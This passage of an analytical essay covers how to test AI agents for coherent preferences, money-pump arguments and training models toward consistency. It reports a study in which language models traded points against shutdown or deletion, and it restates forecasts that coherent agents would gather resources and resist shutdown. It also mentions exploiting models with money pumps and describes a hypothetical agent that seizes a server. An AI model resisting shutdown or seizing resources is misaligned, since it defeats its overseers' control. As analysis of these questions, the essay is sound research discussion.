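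Sampling error and a random search order both make answers vary from run to run, but their effects differ when one of two good options becomes much better. A maximizer with noisy judgment then picks the better option almost every time. A satisficer who searches in random order still picks the other about half the time, because she stops at the first option that reaches her threshold.

Suppose an agent splits its answers evenly between A and B, and the tester then offers a choice between B and A+, which is A with a very small improvement, such as an added dollar. An agent that was indifferent between A and B will choose A+, but an agent that can't compare them may still split its answers. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls this missing comparison a *preferential gap*.

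| Agent | Choice between A+ and A | Choice between A+ and B |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent between A and B | always A+ | always A+ |
| Has a preferential gap between A and B | always A+ | either, about equally often |
| Satisficer who accepts all three and searches in random order | either, equally often | either, equally often |

An agent that always takes the first option listed would give the same averages as the satisficer until the tester put an unacceptable option first, which the satisficer would skip. An agent that draws one of two rankings for each question, with B at the top of one and at the bottom of the other, would give the same answers as the agent with a gap. Gustafsson discusses a proposal by Wlodek Rabinowicz to model incomplete preferences as a set of complete rankings among which the agent is undecided. On that view these two agents are closely related, so the test's failure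 to distinguish them may not be a flaw.

Testers who present options as lists can also check a property that Rubinstein and Salant call partition independence. The tester cuts a list into shorter lists, has the agent choose from each, and then has it choose among the winners. The property holds if the final choice matches the agent's choice from the whole list. A maximizer has this property, and so does a satisficer who reads from the top. If shuffling a list changes a model's choices but they still satisfy partition independence, a threshold can explain them. If they violate it, the tester should look for another explanation, such as a standard that changes with the length of the list.

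Increasing one consequence in small steps can show how an agent trades off two objectives. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) told language models to pick 1, 2 or 3 and to maximize their points, which equaled the number they picked. Picking 3 also brought a penalty for the model, such as less computing capacity, shutdown or deletion, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In another version, picking 2 brought free time instead. They asked each question 50 times at each intensity. A model that weighs the penalty against the points should pick 3 less often as the intensity rises, while a model with a threshold should switch away from 3 abruptly. Intensity 0 means no penalty, so a model that still avoids 3 there is reacting to the wording, such as the word "shutdown".

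Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, 26 showed no detectable trade-off. Five of the 48 were meaningfully coherent according to the abstract, but the introduction's figure of 8.3% would make it four. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that current systems lack unified preferences. The 26 combinations are weak support for that conclusion, because the prompt gave the models the goal of scoring points. A model that picked 3 every time would show no trade-off, but all its choices would fit a ranking that puts points first.

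### How far one result should move an observer

By Bayes' rule, a test result multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the result's probabilities under each. The satisficer with threshold 2 has two acceptable options, and four menus contain both. If she searches in random order, she passes a test on these menus with probability 1/8. A maximizer always passes, so a pass multiplies the odds in favor of the maximizer by 8. If the satisficer searches in a fixed order, she always passes too, and a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

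Suppose an observer initially considers the three agents equally likely. After a pass, she should assign probability 8/17 (47%) each to the maximizer and the fixed-order satisficer, and 1/17 (6%) to the random-order satisficer. If the agent faces the same four menus again and the eight choices together contain no conflict, the random-order satisficer's chance of having passed falls to 1/128, but the maximizer's probability rises only to 49.8%. Further passes can never raise it above one half. To go higher, the observer needs another kind of evidence, such as a record of the search or options whose value she already knows.

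A violation would rule out a perfect maximizer, but real agents make mistakes. If the maximizer chooses her second-best option instead of her best 2% of the time, she violates WARP on the four menus with probability 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%, compared with 87.5% for the random-order satisficer. A violation then favors the satisficer by about 11 to 1, and a pass now favors the maximizer by only 7.4 to 1. An observer who was 95% sure the agent was this maximizer rather than the satisficer should still be about 63% sure after one violation.

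### The argument from money pumps

Some people who forecast the behavior of advanced AI expect violations to disappear as agents become more capable. Thornley reconstructs their argument roughly like this:

1. If an agent's choices don't fit expected utility maximization, it is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none.
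2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So the choices of sufficiently advanced agents will fit expected utility maximization.

They typically add that such agents are likely to gather resources and resist being shut down.

In an early version of this argument, AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) predicted that self-improving systems of any design would tend to express their goals as utility functions and protect those functions from change, unless their designers counteracted the tendency. His reason, given in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), is that any other agent is open to exploitation, which he defines as losing resources with no compensating benefit by the agent's own values.

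Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, illustrates the loss with fruit. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and her second only if it is worth at most 2. She has lost 3 apples and gained nothing, so we can tell that she did badly without knowing how much she likes oranges. The money pump index measures this kind of loss for shoppers.

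Gustafsson gives a careful philosophical defense of the claim that violators lose. In his opening example, a professor has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because it pays a lot more. She prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and she prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean charges her $20 for each swap, so after three swaps she has her first offer back and is $60 poorer.

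### Planning ahead and sticking to a plan

The professor can avoid going around the circle if she knows the dean's plan. She foresees that she would pay for the last swap, back to the full professorship. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave her with the full professorship minus the fees, which she likes less than the assistant professorship. So she accepts the first swap and declines the second.

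Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed a pump that works on people who plan ahead. In terms of the professor's contracts, the dean makes three offers in turn, and the game ends as soon as she accepts one:

- pay $20 and keep the full professorship;
- swap it for the associate professorship;
- swap it for the assistant professorship.

She reasons backward from the last offer, which she would accept because she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with the assistant professorship, so she would accept the second offer and get the associate professorship, which she prefers to the assistant one. Refusing the first offer would then make her an associate professor, and she would rather pay $20 and remain a full professor. She therefore pays for a position she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers, although she knew everything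 the dean knew. In an extended version, Gustafsson raises the loss to over a million dollars.

She could still save her money by deciding at the start to refuse all three offers and sticking to that decision, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness because its requirements apply to each action separately. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice as a way out. Both address what rationality requires of the professor, whereas a forecast about AI depends on what a system will do. A program that makes a plan and carries it out could have cyclic preferences, and so fail a WARP test on separate menus, without losing its $20 to a trader.

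An agent may also keep its inconsistencies because removing them isn't worth the trouble, especially if the losses are small. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the expected utility theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer. In Echenique and colleagues' supermarket records, the losses to a hypothetical trader centered on about $12.80 a month. Language models may be more vulnerable, since anyone with access can question them at length. Andrews cites work by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper showing that an adversary can build money pumps from models' intransitive preferences, and sets of bets that guarantee a profit from their inconsistent probabilities.

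Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve, but argues that a powerful AI will look coherent to humans if they can't see its remaining mistakes. That is plausible, but it doesn't cover an agent that avoids losses by some means other than coherence.

### Agents with missing preferences

Preferential gaps may allow an agent to do that. According to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. (Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble never reverses the agent's preference between them.) Thornley points out that this theorem is not about dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem, which people also cite, deals with dominated strategies but assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.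 The case for completeness therefore depends on money-pump arguments, which need further assumptions.

The simplest money pump for completeness goes back to Ruth Chang. An agent holds A and can give it up for a choice between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. It has a preferential gap between B and each version of A. Its preferences therefore allow it to give up A and then take A−. If it does both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

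But nothing forces the agent to do both. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one the agent has already turned down. After giving up A, it would take B. If the agent knows which choices are coming and its strict preferences are transitive, this policy never makes it act against a preference. Suppose it has turned down X and now faces Y and Z, and the policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X. Taking Z would go against a preference only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that plans ahead would never have given up X for two worse options.

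Gustafsson objects to reasoning of this kind because it honors a sunk cost. Once A is gone, the agent is choosing between B and A−, and he thinks its earlier options shouldn't matter. In his view, the mistake was giving up A. This is a serious argument about rationality, but it gives little reason to expect complete preferences in AI systems, since the policy protects an agent from loss whether or not following it is rational. The policy does require memory, however. A language model that answers each question in a new conversation has no record of what it turned down, so it can't follow the policy across conversations unless someone supplies that record.

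Even an agent that follows the policy can fail a menu test. Suppose that in three separate tests it takes B over A, A− over B, and A over A−. These choices form a cycle, which violates SARP, but only the last one expresses a strict preference. A tester should use a slightly improved option to check for gaps before predicting that a more capable version of the agent would stop choosing in a cycle.

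Cycles of strict preference are harder to defend. Gustafsson's money-pump argument against them doesn't assume completeness, but his arguments for transitivity and independence do. For continuity, he claims to have only something close to a money pump. So money pumps give a capable agent that lacks resolve a reason to avoid strict cycles, but a much weaker reason to satisfy all the axioms of expected utility.

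### What a pass leaves open

Even if capable agents do become coherent, a forecast of catastrophe needs other premises, because coherence restricts how an agent's choices relate to one another but leaves its aims open. Yudkowsky says so himself. He imagines Robert, a hospital administrator who spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as he can. If Robert takes every option that costs less than $500,000 a life and rejects every one that costs more than $600,000, his choices fit a price of $510,000 or $590,000 equally well, and he may never have thought of a price. An administrator who valued one child as much as five grandparents could be just as coherent.

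A pass also doesn't show how hard an agent would work for what it prefers. In a budget test, the tester sets the income and the agent can only divide it. Almost any agent that wants more goods would like a larger budget, but the test offers no way to get one, so it can't distinguish an agent that accepts its 100 points from one that would steal another 100.

A pass also doesn't show what the agent would choose outside the range of the test. Suppose one agent wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as many as it can get up to 100. They choose alike from menus that offer 100 or fewer. Their choices can differ only when more than 100 are available, and forecasts of catastrophic maximizing are about much larger numbers. Describing an agent's options as whole histories of the world doesn't solve this problem, because any behavior fits some utility function over histories.

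A violation doesn't show that an agent is safe. An agent might take control of a server whenever that is on the menu and choose in circles among everything else. It would fail SARP, but only because of choices that nobody worries about. An agent that picked a harmful option nine times out of ten from the same menu would also violate WARP and still do a great deal of harm. To predict either catastrophe or safety, an observer needs to know which options the agent ranks highest and what it does when it can increase its own resources.

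### Training a model to pass

Developers could also train a model to be consistent. Andrews proposes generating budgets, collecting the model's choices and penalizing it by 1 minus its CCEI. The shopper who bought (4, 2) and then (2, 4) has a CCEI of 0.8, so a model that made the same choices would receive a penalty of 0.2. The penalty requires no human feedback or correct answers. Since it doesn't favor any particular utility function, Andrews suggests using it alongside other training signals. He stresses that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible goals.

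The penalty can reach zero without the model acquiring anything we would call a goal. The shopper could bring it to zero by buying more of the cheaper drink, (2, 6) and then (6, 2), which shows some response to prices. She could also spend half her money on each drink every time, which gives (2.5, 5) and (5, 2.5). Andrews suggests having a second model search for problems on which the first one fails. That should expose many shortcuts, but not equal spending, because an agent with constant budget shares satisfies GARP on every possible set of budgets.

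A pass is weaker evidence of an underlying goal if the model trained on the test. On the budgets that Chen and colleagues used, 99.9% of random choosers violated GARP, so a pass by a model untrained on the test favors a maximizer over a random chooser by about 1,000 to 1. After successful training, a model passes whether it has stable preferences or has only learned a rule that avoids the training penalty, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is close to 1 to 1. A pass on tasks unlike those in training would be stronger evidence. If the model trained on groceries, the tester could use menus of charities, or budgets in which the quantities stay the same but one good becomes worthless.

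Consistency is more informative when nobody trained for it. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model by reinforcement learning to forecast events and found that its forecasts contradicted one another less often, even though the training didn't reward consistency. The result concerns beliefs rather than goals, but it shows that training for success at a task can improve consistency as a side effect.

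In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) object to training on a penalty. The penalty may affect training in unexpected ways, and someone has to choose its weight. They also cite evidence that CCEI scores depend strongly on how an experiment measures them. They put consistency into the training data instead. They took Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts time series, and trained it further on 40,000 simulated shoppers who each faced 50 budgets over three goods. For each budget, a program drew a random division of the money and kept it only if the shopper's record still satisfied GARP.

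They then used the model to predict the choices of 154 real people, apparently the same people Dembo and colleagues studied, since 20 of them passed GARP in both studies. They gave the model each person's first 35 choices and the coming prices. The extra training reduced the average error from the original Chronos-2's by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next five, ten or fifteen. Over ten choices, the predictions improved for 121 people and got worse for 33.

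This gain doesn't show that GARP itself helped. Aguiar and Kashaev compared the trained model with the original and with random guesses, but not with a model trained on simulated shoppers who divided their money at random. Such a model would also have learned that spending adds up to the budget and that the same money buys less when a price rises. If it had predicted people's choices equally well, the simulated shoppers' consistency with GARP would have added nothing.

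A pass by the forecasting model would not show anything about its own goals either, because its outputs are predictions of what someone else will buy. If those predictions satisfied GARP, a utility function would rationalize them, but it would describe the shoppers the model had learned to imitate.
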